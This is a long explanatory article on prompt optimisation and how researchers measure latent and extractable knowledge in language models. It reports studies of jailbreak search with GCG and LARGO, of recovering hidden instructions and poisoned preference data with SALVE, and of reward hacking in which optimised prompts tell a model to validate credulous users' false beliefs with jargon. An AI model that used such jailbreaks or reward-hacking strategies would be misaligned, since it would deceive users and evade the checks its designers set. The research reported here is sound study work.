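# Prompt optimisation and the latent and extractable knowledge of language models

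## What are latent knowledge, extractable knowledge and prompt optimisation?

Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for the input that gets the best answers from a language model, without changing the model itself. Engineers use it because two requests that mean the same thing to a person can get a right answer and a wrong one from the same model. Researchers also use it to measure what a model learned from its training. If a better prompt makes a model correctly answer questions it had been getting wrong, the information may have been in the model all along. But the search may also have written some of the answers into the prompt, and much of the research on the subject depends on distinguishing these two cases.

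A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next or fill a gap. The prompt is the text someone gives the model to continue or complete. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and then stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer, so they differ with every input. A pattern of activations that carries information about something, such as a person's birthplace, is a representation of it. Researchers find such patterns by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations.

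Models can also pick up a task from the prompt alone. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a description of the task and a few demonstrations, and the model handles a new case without any change to its weights. A prompt can therefore supply information to a model as well as request it.

Latent knowledge is information that a model's weights or activations encode, whether or not the model ever expresses it. Extractable knowledge is what a stated method can get the model to express with a stated budget of data and search. The budget has to be part of the definition. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) separates "explicit" knowledge, which one gets by sampling answers to well-chosen prompts, from "implicit" knowledge, which one gets by running any algorithm that has access to the model's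 probabilities. It fixes a computation budget for both. The paper's reason is that sampling a particular answer even once takes on the order of 1/P draws, where P is the answer's probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million is practically out of reach by sampling alone, though anyone with access to the model's probabilities can look up that answer's probability directly.

### The search as a formula

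Prompt optimisation fits in one line:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(M_{\theta}(p,x_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \theta\ \text{fixed}$$

Here M is the model, θ is its weights, x is an input such as "Dante", and y is the right answer, "Florence". The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The best prompt, p*, is the one with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. Ordinary training lowers the same kind of average by changing θ, whereas prompt optimisation changes only p.

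The search needs examples, a score, a space of candidate prompts (𝒫 in the formula) and a strategy for moving through that space. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the strategy as a separate component. The formula minimises a loss, but recent work often maximises a score, which is equivalent once the sign is reversed. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) maximises a task score averaged over pairs of questions and answers. The objective in *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) explicitly depends on the dataset, the metric and the model, so a different prompt may be best if any of them changes.

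The candidates can be hard or soft prompts. Hard prompts consist of ordinary tokens from the model's vocabulary, though they don't have to read like a sentence. Soft prompts are sequences of trained vectors that the experimenter feeds to the model in place of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens in the model), and they don't have to match any words. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for testing factual knowledge, uses the same division, under the names discrete and continuous prompts.

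For facts, a common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, minimise. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, give an example using BERT, a 2018 model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. Given "DirectX is developed by" and a blank, BERT ranked Intel first and the correct answer, Microsoft, second with a log probability of −2.21, so the loss was 2.21. A wording mined from Wikipedia, in which the blank "released the DirectX", put Microsoft first and reduced the loss to 1.77. The paraphrase "DirectX is created by" also put Microsoft first, but only because Intel's probability had fallen further than Microsoft's, and the loss rose slightly to 2.23. Loss and accuracy usually improve together, but a search that optimises one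 will not always pick the prompt that is best by the other.

### Four claims about Dante's birthplace

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Saying that a model "knows" this fact can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What it means for Dante | How one would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | The weights hold information that ties Dante to Florence | Only indirectly, by way of the other claims |
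| Readable | A probe picks out Florence from the activations that Dante's name produces | Train a probe on other people, then apply it to Dante |
| Extractable | Some prompt makes the model answer "Florence" | Search for such a prompt |
| Stated | The model answers "Florence" to "Where was Dante born?" | Ask |

A model can encode a fact that a probe fails to read. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had six sentences, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. With one biography per person, always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, but they linked the birth city to the preceding text and hardly at all to the person's name. A nearly linear probe reading the activations just after the name identified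 the first token of the city 5.9% of the time, against a baseline of 2.5%. After the text had also given the birth date, the probe scored 100%.

Asking the model questions worked little better. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model (trained it further, changing its weights) on questions about half of the people, and it then answered 9.7% of the questions about the other half. With five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, that figure rose to 96.6%, and the probe could read the attributes from the name almost every time. The experiment used small models and synthetic text. Real training data describes someone as famous as Dante in many different wordings, so a probe could probably read his birthplace from his name. The result is more worrying for obscure people who are described on only one page. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the same series, therefore counts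 memorised and extractable facts separately, and again uses fine-tuning to extract them.

A successful probe also doesn't guarantee that a prompt will succeed. The probe has its own trained weights and works directly on the activations, and the model's later computation may not use the same pattern when it forms an answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels to three open-weight models and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each. They also trained a probe to score candidate answers from the models' activations. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

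The probe had an easier task than the model, because the experimenters added the true answer to the probe's list of candidates, while the model had to generate it. They also used only one wording of each question, and the model might have answered correctly with a different prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that knowledge that seems hidden may often be recallable in the right context.

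A plain question may fail to get a fact that another prompt can extract, as the DirectX example indicates. Larger models still have this problem. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as "encoded" if the model can supply it when the prompt is the original passage, either cut off just before the answer or ending in a question about it. In the table's terms, this is extraction with a very favourable prompt. By this test, the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without the passage, and without writing out any reasoning first, the same models failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

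Part of that gap comes from a strict standard. A model passes only if it answers four questions about a fact, two in each direction. A model might state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The failure rate would be lower with a single plain question. Even so, when allowed to reason before answering, the models that Calderon and colleagues class as optimised for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. This is hard to explain if the information was missing.

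### LAMA and the lower bound

The idea of using prompts to measure what a model encodes goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the LAMA (Language Model Analysis) benchmark. LAMA turns facts into sentences with a blank. The researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 single tokens as candidates for the object. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the missing object correctly. The largest part, T-REx, covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each.

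The smaller version of BERT got 31.1% of the T-REx facts right, and the larger version got 32.3%. On a separate set of 2,937 birthplaces, they scored 14.9% and 16.1%. These models are old, so the absolute figures no longer matter much. However, always giving the most common answer for each relation would score about 22% on T-REx, so the raw percentages overstate how many separate facts the models recalled.

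Petroni and colleagues noticed that, for some relations, certain templates worked better than others. Much later work relies on their argument that a wrong answer to one template does not show that the model lacks the fact, because another template might have retrieved it. Accuracy with a hand-written prompt is therefore a lower bound on what the model encodes. They compared this to a conventional database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for", even though it contains the data.

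If that is right, a better prompt should tighten the bound, and prompt optimisation is a way to measure knowledge. Jiang and colleagues tried this by gathering up to 40 candidate prompts per relation, through mining Wikipedia and paraphrasing, and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a separate training set of facts. Accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.1% for the smaller BERT model and from 32.3% to 39.4% for the larger one. A weighted combination of several prompts raised the smaller model's accuracy to 39.6%. If these scores are lower bounds, BERT had encoded the additional facts from the start and the hand-written templates had failed to extract them.

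Let K be the set of facts that the model encodes and C(p) the set that it answers correctly with prompt p. If C(p) lies inside K for every prompt, the size of C(p) can never exceed the size of K, and the prompt with the most correct answers gives the tightest lower bound on the size of K. The assumption that C(p) lies inside K may fail, however, because a model can guess correctly. When asked where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, the larger BERT gave five Italian cities, with Rome and Florence, the correct answer, tied for first. A model that encoded nothing about Conti but a lot about Italian names could produce the same list. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT's correct answers might come from patterns of words occurring together.

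With optimised prompts, the argument needs a further, usually unstated, premise that the prompt adds no information about the answers. This is easy to accept for "was born in", but less obvious for a prompt that an algorithm has tuned on hundreds of birthplaces. Zhong and colleagues traced the premise to an assumption that facts about some people don't help predict facts about others, so that learning that Dante was born in Florence would not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. If that were true, keeping the test facts out of the training set, as Jiang and colleagues did, would be enough to satisfy the premise. Zhong and colleagues showed that the assumption does not hold.

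### Eliciting and inducing

The lower-bound argument depends on the distinction in the subtitle of Zhong and colleagues' paper, "Learning vs. Learning to Recall". A prompt elicits when it brings out structure that the model encoded before prompt optimisation, and induces when its own content creates structure that the model had not encoded.

Suppose a search finds a prompt with which BERT answers "Florence" for Dante. If the answer comes from a link between Dante and Florence in the weights, the prompt has elicited the fact. But the prompt might instead push the model towards "Florence" for any Italian-sounding name. The answers for Dante and Conti would then both be right, even though the model used no link between either man and the city. In that case the prompt has induced the pattern of answers, although the pattern also depends on the model's ability to recognise Italian-sounding names.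 Many real prompts probably do some of both, so it makes little sense to ask whether a prompt elicits or induces without specifying what is being elicited or induced.

A prompt may elicit a fact, a skill or a conceptual structure, and the evidence differs for each. A fact like Dante's birthplace has one right answer, which anyone can check without the model, and a prompt can supply it in a few tokens. A skill is the ability to carry out a task on new inputs, such as translating a sentence or finding an answer in a passage. No prompt of ordinary length can list the right outputs for every possible input, so good performance on new inputs is better evidence of a skill than a single correct answer is of a fact. A prompt that includes the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" and then asks for his birthplace supplies the fact and elicits the skill of reading.

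Conceptual structure is the pattern of similarities, categories and relations among concepts that a model's answers or activations show, such as that a raven is more like a crow than like a bat, or that birds have wings. LAMA tested some of it with items from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, and the results show that an answer key measures it poorly. To complete "Birds have", the larger BERT put "wings" first, "nests" second and "feathers" third. The key had "feathers", so the model got no credit, although "wings" is also correct. Conceptual structure is a pattern across many such answers, and no outside list of correct answers exists for how a particular model groups its concepts. A researcher who optimises a prompt for conceptual structure therefore needs another target, usually human judgements, and a close match may then reflect the optimisation towards that target as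 much as anything the model encoded beforehand.

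## How do optimisers find prompts, and what does their wording show?

A prompt of 20 words from a vocabulary of 46,137 can take more than $10^{93}$ forms, so no search can try them all. An optimiser needs a way to guess which changes to the current prompt will improve the score. It can use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, search over vectors that need not correspond to tokens, or have a second language model rewrite the prompt based on the first model's errors. The choice of method determines who can run the search and whether a person can read the result.

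| Family | Early example | Access the search needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | AutoPrompt (2020) | The weights, to compute gradients | Ordinary tokens, rarely readable |
| Soft-prompt training | Prompt tuning (2021) | The weights, and an input that accepts vectors | Vectors with no fixed wording |
| Rewriting by a language model | OPRO (2023) | The model's answers | Readable instructions |

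### Replacing tokens

AutoPrompt, by Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, adds a few "trigger" tokens to the input of a model like BERT and keeps changing them to improve the model's score on a task. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) traces AutoPrompt to HotFlip, a 2018 method that fooled text classifiers by swapping characters. The search needs examples, a loss and a fixed number of token positions, which it first fills with arbitrary tokens.

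With 20 positions and 46,137 possible words, there are over 900,000 ways to change a single word, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model on all the examples. The gradient gives a cheap estimate for all of them at once. It records how the loss would change if each number in a token's embedding moved slightly. If $e_j$ is the embedding of the token now at position j and $e_w$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, the loss after the swap is roughly

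$$L(p_{j\to w})\approx L(p)+(e_w-e_j)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_j}L(p)$$

A strongly negative last term means that the swap should help. The estimate is reliable only for small moves, however, and going from one word to another is a large move. The optimiser therefore uses the formula to make a shortlist, and one update goes like this:

1. Run the model on a batch of examples and compute the gradient at each position of the prompt.
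2. Shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each position.
3. Run the model again with replacements from the shortlist and measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and repeat.

These are the steps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 successor to AutoPrompt. Researchers mostly use GCG to find "jailbreaks", which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. The search requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can type the finished prompt into a text box.

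### Training vectors

Soft prompts avoid the problem of large moves. The search can shift a vector by any small amount, which is where a gradient is reliable. It starts with a set of vectors, often random. It then runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss for all the vectors together, and moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z L(z)$$

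Here z holds the vectors and η is the step size. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant called this prompt tuning in 2021, and Zhong and colleagues' OptiPrompt applies the same idea to the facts in LAMA. The procedure has hardly changed since. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) trains 128 vectors this way, starting from random values with the same spread as the model's own embeddings.

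The result is a table of numbers that fits one model's embedding space. Users can't paste it into a chat window, and companies that sell only text access to their models usually give outsiders no way to train such a table.

### Rewriting by a second model

OPRO, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, needs no gradients, so it can optimise prompts for a model that is available only through a text interface. A second language model, the optimiser, receives a list of earlier prompts with their scores, along with some examples of the task. It writes new prompts, the target model attempts the task with each one, and the new prompts and scores go on the list for the next round.

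From a score alone, an optimiser can tell that a prompt did badly but not why. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025), also gives the optimiser the errors. *Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) gives a compact version of GEPA's loop. It takes a prompt from a pool, runs the target model with it on a sample of tasks and collects the failures. A language model then critiques the prompt based on those failures and rewrites it to address the critique. The new prompt joins the pool.

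GEPA removes a prompt from the pool only if another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, which is the "Pareto" rule in its name. Suppose one prompt solves the first two of three tasks and another solves only the third. Ranking them by average score would discard the second prompt, but GEPA keeps both, because a later rewrite can build on whatever helps the second prompt solve the third task.

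GEPA can start from a one-line prompt. For a system that answers questions in several steps, it expanded "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query" into detailed instructions. *GEPA* reports that, in most cases, even a single rewrite can bring a large improvement.

*Object Aligner* (2026) uses the optimiser GEPA to test a scoring method. It describes GEPA as state of the art, ranks it ahead of another optimiser, MIPROv2, and says it needs up to 35 times fewer trial answers than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training that changes a model's weights to increase a reward). These comparisons come from earlier work, since *Object Aligner* uses no other optimiser. Papers on newer methods already report higher scores than GEPA's on particular reasoning benchmarks, so its lead may not last.

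The same paper uses GPT-5 as the optimiser and describes a strong optimiser model as recommended practice. This is sensible engineering, but it makes knowledge harder to measure, because when a large model writes the prompt for a small one, facts in the prompt may come from the large model. Token replacement and soft prompts avoid this problem because no second model writes the prompt, although information from the training examples can still get in.

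### Hard prompts that work but make no sense

Even if an optimised prompt brings out what a model encodes, its wording may reveal little about how the model organises that knowledge, judging by the strings that gradient search finds. Melamed and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient search method, on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and on a small model that they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens. For each of thousands of ordinary prompts, they sampled the model's continuations and searched for a different string that made those continuations about as likely.

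For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat". Melamed and colleagues measured each token's influence by removing it and recording the change in the model's output. In the original sentence, the full stop had the most influence (14.80 on their scale), followed by "Tom" (7.65). In the optimised string, the full stop again had the most influence (16.23), followed by "Bee" with only 2.75. "Tom" also appears in the optimised string, but it isn't among the three most influential tokens.

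The optimised strings are sometimes related to the original prompt. For a prompt asking for the web address of a book recommendation site, the search on Pythia-1.4B kept "books", "gateway" and "URL", and removing "URL" had the second-largest effect. Across all the models, nouns and punctuation accounted for most of the influence, as they do in natural prompts. The optimised strings also used more words that were rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that training may have left the embeddings of these words less settled, which would give the search a stronger signal.

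They could also tell optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using a probe that read only a few of the models' activations at the last token. In the instruction-tuned models (those with further training to follow requests), the two kinds of prompt produced similar activations in the early layers, which diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. These models therefore reached nearly the same output through different intermediate activations.

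If nonsense can have the same effect as a sentence about Tom, its words don't reveal how the model interpreted it, which makes it hard to read the string as a description. The experiment is limited as evidence about knowledge because the searches were designed to imitate the effect of existing prompts rather than to find facts, and the models were small. A string that AutoPrompt finds for birthplaces might contain more meaningful words, but it would take a separate test to show whether the model relies on them.

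### Soft prompts in words

A soft prompt has no wording, but a researcher can replace each of its vectors with the token whose embedding is nearest. According to Hu and colleagues, Lester and colleagues tried this and found that individual tokens were often related to the task, but the whole string was largely uninterpretable.

Khashabi and colleagues gave a stronger reason to distrust this method in *Prompt Waywardness* (2022). They trained soft prompts to solve one task while forcing the nearest tokens to spell out a text chosen in advance, such as the definition of a different or even contradictory task. These prompts still performed within about 2% of the best soft prompt of the same length. The researchers had to create the mismatch between text and task on purpose, and an ordinary soft prompt may decode to something more relevant, but a good score doesn't show that it does.

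A newer approach has the model itself describe the trained vectors. LARGO, a 2025 method by Li, Wang and Mao, trains a soft prompt as a suffix to a request and then has the model rewrite that suffix in ordinary sentences, though Li and colleagues wanted fluent jailbreaks rather than interpretations. A related technique trains a single new word for a concept and has the model explain it. Hu and colleagues put the soft prompt where the model's standing instructions (the system prompt) normally go, and ask the model to repeat those instructions. Nobody yet understands very well why models can put learned vectors into words. They often fail, and instead answer with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeat the user's request.

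### Recovering a hidden instruction from numbers

To check whether such a text is accurate, researchers need a case where the right answer is known. Hu and colleagues found one in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't mention it. In the standard example, a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on those numbers. The student may then be more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

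Hu and colleagues left the weights alone and searched for a system prompt that made the teacher's numbers as likely as possible. In theory, the best answer is the hidden instruction itself. Let s* be that instruction and s any other system prompt. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot\mid x,s^{*}))\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^{*})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\big]$$

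The first part, H, measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and doesn't depend on s. The second part, which is never negative, measures the mismatch between the answers that the two prompts produce. It is zero when s is the hidden instruction, and under mild conditions on the weights, no other prompt makes it zero. The proof assumes unlimited data and unfiltered answers, so in practice Hu and colleagues could only hope to find an instruction with a similar meaning.

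Their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), trains a soft prompt on the numbers and then has the model put it into words one sentence at a time. In each round, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial texts. It then tests each of the 64 candidates as a system prompt on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss for the next round.

For the main test, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four animals and 10,000 number sequences per animal, and ran each method five times per animal. The table shows the loss on held-out sequences, how many of each method's 20 texts named the animal, and how often the model chose that animal as its favourite when given the text as its system prompt. GBDA is another gradient-based search for hard prompts.

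| Source of the prompt | Loss | Names the animal | Model chooses the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden instruction | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

A simpler version of SALVE, which sampled complete texts and kept the best one, also named the animal 18 times. The sentence-by-sentence search therefore added little in this test, though it helped in harder ones. OPRO's optimiser, GPT-5.4-mini, received only numbers and scores, and it wrote generic instructions for solving number puzzles.

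GBDA and LARGO reached almost the same loss, 0.452 and 0.449, but GBDA produced gibberish that barely affected the model's choice of animal, while LARGO's texts were readable and affected it much more. A low loss on the training task therefore doesn't determine a prompt's wording or its effect on other questions. The proof that there is only one best prompt applies only at the exact minimum, which none of these searches reached.

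SALVE mainly recovers a description of the data. When Hu and colleagues trained two Llama-3 models on numbers from teachers with hidden animal preferences, the students hardly changed their favourite animal, but SALVE still recovered the trait from the numbers. A text about cats thus described accurately how the data was made, but was a poor description of the student trained on it. Although such a text does not list what the model knows about cats, the search does depend on the model's knowledge, because it works only if the model's response to "you love cats" affects the numbers it writes.

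The method was less reliable when the researchers created the teacher's preference by adding a vector to its activations instead of instructing it. In about a third of those runs, SALVE's candidates included a text that named the animal, but it selected another that fitted the numbers better. A short text can't always express everything that distinguishes a dataset.

Another test used real preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. The researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for their agreement with an instruction to flatter the user or cause harm, although the selected pairs looked unrelated to either. They ran SALVE three times on the selected data for each of five models, and did the same with randomly chosen pairs as a control. They then gave each recovered text to a language model, which generated five guesses about how training on the data would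 change behaviour, and used a second model to check whether any guess matched the hidden trait.

For almost every model, at least one of the three texts scored highly, while texts from the random pairs scored near zero. This control makes it unlikely that SALVE produces descriptions of flattery or malice regardless of the data. But some details in the texts don't come from the data. One text correctly advised avoiding anything negative about people but also included a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs", and texts from a Qwen model switched into Chinese partway through. A reader without the original instruction would struggle to tell which parts to ignore.

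### What GEPA puts into a prompt

Prompts that a language model writes are easier to read from the start. Pandey and colleagues studied how GEPA's prompts changed during a search on two sets of problems. The problems were graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond and algebra theorems that a model had to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted the problems, criticised the prompts and rewrote them.

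The final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones. Early versions mostly described what to do, while later ones explained how to do it. The later algebra prompts mentioned Eisenstein's criterion (a test for whether a polynomial can be factored), warned about common mistakes in Lean, and included a procedure for dealing with false statements. The science prompts added techniques such as counting loops in quantum field theory.

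DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompt, so it could already state Eisenstein's criterion. The line that GEPA added probably reminded the model of the criterion rather than teaching it. The training problems provided the information that this technique would be useful. The prompt may therefore have elicited the mathematics while supplying a guess about what the problems would require.

The gains were small. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 91.67% with the initial GEPA prompt to 100% with the final one on algebra, and from 88.89% to 94.44% on GPQA. Every score that Pandey and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each test set had only 36 questions. If so, the model answered three more questions correctly on algebra and two more on GPQA. A hand-written prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 97.22% on algebra, which would be one fewer correct answer than with the final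 GEPA prompt.

The optimised prompts helped other models less. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 50.00% to 61.11% on algebra but did no better on GPQA than with a simple hand-written prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same with the initial and final GEPA prompts, and did better with the hand-written step-by-step prompt on both sets. Pandey and colleagues conclude that GEPA finds "local" logic that suits one model. If that is right, some of the wording reflects the model rather than the subject, because Eisenstein's criterion is equally true for every model. But with so few questions and one search process, chance could explain much of the difference.

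### Eliciting knowledge and supplying it

Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, argue that prompt optimisation should explicitly separate eliciting knowledge a model has from supplying knowledge it lacks. They reason that better instructions can't bring out a fact the model doesn't have, so an optimiser for a specialist subject should write the missing facts into the prompt. They found that most existing methods add few such facts. A language model counted the domain-specific points in prompts from OPRO and two similar optimisers, and the average for each optimiser was below 15.

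Their own optimiser, KPPO, is designed to supply knowledge. It uses a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, to identify which facts were missing when the target model got questions wrong, and adds them to the prompt. It then tests the new version on ten recent questions and selects for prompts that fix errors while changing few other answers. For Llama 3.1-8B, the finished prompts contained an average of 56.8 pieces of domain knowledge, 26 times as many as OPRO's.

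MedConceptsQA, one of the tasks used to test KPPO, asks what medical codes mean. A prompt from an older optimiser advised the model to "analyze prefixes, suffixes, and their implications", which doesn't help anyone who has never learned the codes. KPPO's prompt included the fact that the suffix "0Z" stands for "No Device". KPPO raised Llama's accuracy on the task from 28.3% to 51.7%, while OPRO raised it to 30.0%. Across all 15 tasks in finance, law and medicine, Llama's average accuracy was 60.1% without optimisation, 61.5% with OPRO and 67.6% with KPPO.

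It is fairly clear that much of the gain on medical codes came from outside the model. Showing Llama the most similar training questions raised its accuracy to 46.7%, most of the way to KPPO's score. The researchers had also chosen the training questions for their similarity to the test questions, so facts that corrected training answers were likely to help on the test. This is reasonable for producing a useful prompt, but it would invalidate the experiment as a measure of what Llama had encoded.

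The contrast with older methods is less clear than the medical codes suggest. When Xu and colleagues gave PromptAgent, one of the supposedly elicitation-based optimisers, as many rounds as KPPO, it raised Qwen 2.5-7B from 35.0% to 50.0% on the same task. KPPO raised it to 53.3%, the same score Qwen got with web search. The scores are multiples of 1/60, so KPPO's lead over PromptAgent was probably two questions.

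A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. As Petroni and colleagues argued, a model that fails with one prompt may still encode it. Adding the fact to the prompt will fix the answer whether the model lacked it or failed to recall it. Xu and colleagues show convincingly that a prompt can supply knowledge, but counting the facts in a prompt doesn't show which of them the model already had.

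A successful prompt can also contain false statements, because its score depends on the model's answers and not on whether the prompt itself is accurate. Xu and colleagues followed one prompt about dental materials through its revisions. At step 25 it wrongly listed a root-canal sealer called RealSeal among urethane-based products, and the search didn't correct the mistake until step 50. In an audit by a stronger language model with human checks, 92.5% of the statements in KPPO's prompts were accurate. When the researchers instead selected prompts by accuracy on the full validation set, the figure fell to 83.4%.

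### Prompts that state how to exploit a reward

Readable prompts may be better evidence about what a reward encourages. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), used them to study reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward instead of doing what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning stores the strategy in the model's weights, where people can't easily read it, but GEPA optimises the prompt, so the strategy has to be written there in words.

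The researchers built three tasks with deliberate flaws. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs, and the model could see notes from past conversations. Some notes described users who followed AI advice without question, and the reward favoured agreeing with those users while correcting the sceptical ones. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and criticised its own work, which a second model graded. Admitting a mistake could lower the grade, so the reward favoured false confidence.

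Biddulph and Carroll ran both GEPA and reinforcement learning on three tasks and compared results with similar rates of reward hacking. They looked for a description of the exploit in GEPA's system prompts, and for any mention of it in the reasoning that the models trained with reinforcement learning wrote before answering. GEPA's prompts described frequent exploits in a large majority of cases, and on every task they did so more consistently than the trained models' reasoning.

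The prompt for the second task explicitly instructs the model to look through the user's history, classify the user as a "Skeptic" or "Believer", and then debunk the belief for skeptics or validate it for believers. It also recommends using words like "Quantum" and "RFID" with believers. The trained models very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated users differently based on how trusting they were.

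This text reflects the reward more than the model's beliefs. Optimised prompts for the same task often advised sending sceptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward contained a criterion for suggesting that those users talk to a human. A reader could have inferred that criterion from the prompts without seeing the reward's code. The line about "Quantum" and "RFID" is very weak evidence of whether the model believes that bathroom tiles can track people. The model had to be able to write convincing pseudoscience, but it could do that without believing it.

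The researchers tested whether the stated strategy drove the behaviour by having a language model delete the parts of the prompts that described the exploits. Hacking generally decreased, the flawed reward fell, and performance improved by the standard the designers cared about. This is better evidence than the wording alone because it shows that the deleted text affected the behaviour.

Deleting them didn't always remove the problem. In the multiple-choice task, some hints looked like scripts that graded the answer. One leftover sentence described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". It didn't mention cheating, but it made the model copy the answer from such scripts more often. In the task with false beliefs, a leftover list of jargon still tended to make the model agree with users. So even fluent instructions can work partly through associations a reader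 might miss, though Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely unreadable prompt.

Keeping prompts readable may also limit their performance. In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning. Giving GEPA example answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, even without that model's written reasoning. Better search might close the rest, or some of what the trained models learned may be hard to put into words.

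An optimised prompt can also leave out an exploit that the model uses without being told. Even before optimisation, the model often skipped the self-criticism in an early version of the word-chain task. The prompt didn't have to recommend skipping it, so Biddulph and Carroll had to demand the criticism more forcefully to make the task a useful test. The same probably applies to knowledge. If a model uses a fact correctly without help, adding it to the prompt won't improve the score, so the optimiser is unlikely to include it.

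## Can an optimised prompt supply the answers itself?

KPPO's prompts supplied knowledge, such as the meaning of the suffix "0Z", in readable sentences. A prompt can also supply answers without stating any fact, by pushing the model towards a good guess. Zhong and colleagues found this in 2021 when they checked the results of their own method, OptiPrompt, on BERT. BERT is now mostly of historical interest, but the same problem can arise whenever someone tunes a prompt on examples and treats the higher score as a measure of what the model knows.

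### OptiPrompt's scores on LAMA

OptiPrompt trains a separate soft prompt for each of the 41 relations in the largest part of LAMA. The prompt's vectors can start from random values, but starting from the embeddings of the words in the hand-written template works slightly better. For each relation, Zhong and colleagues trained on 800 facts and used another 200 to choose settings. Shin and colleagues had collected these facts for AutoPrompt, and none of them appears in LAMA.

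| Prompt | All facts | Without helpful names |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| Mined or paraphrased (Jiang and colleagues) | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt, five vectors from random values | 47.6% | 37.5% |
| OptiPrompt, starting from the template | 48.6% | 38.4% |

The right-hand column leaves out questions where the subject's name makes the answer easy to guess. OptiPrompt clearly leads in both columns. If the scores were lower bounds on what the model knows, the hand-written templates would have missed more than a third of what OptiPrompt found.

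The gains were very uneven, though. For birthplaces, OptiPrompt scored 20.6%, slightly below the hand-written template's 21.1%. For capitals, the hand-written templates were still the best prompts. But for religion, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 76.5%, and for musical genre from 0.8% to 63.6%. It would be odd if BERT had encoded the religion of three-quarters of the subjects and a reasonable template had extracted almost none of it.

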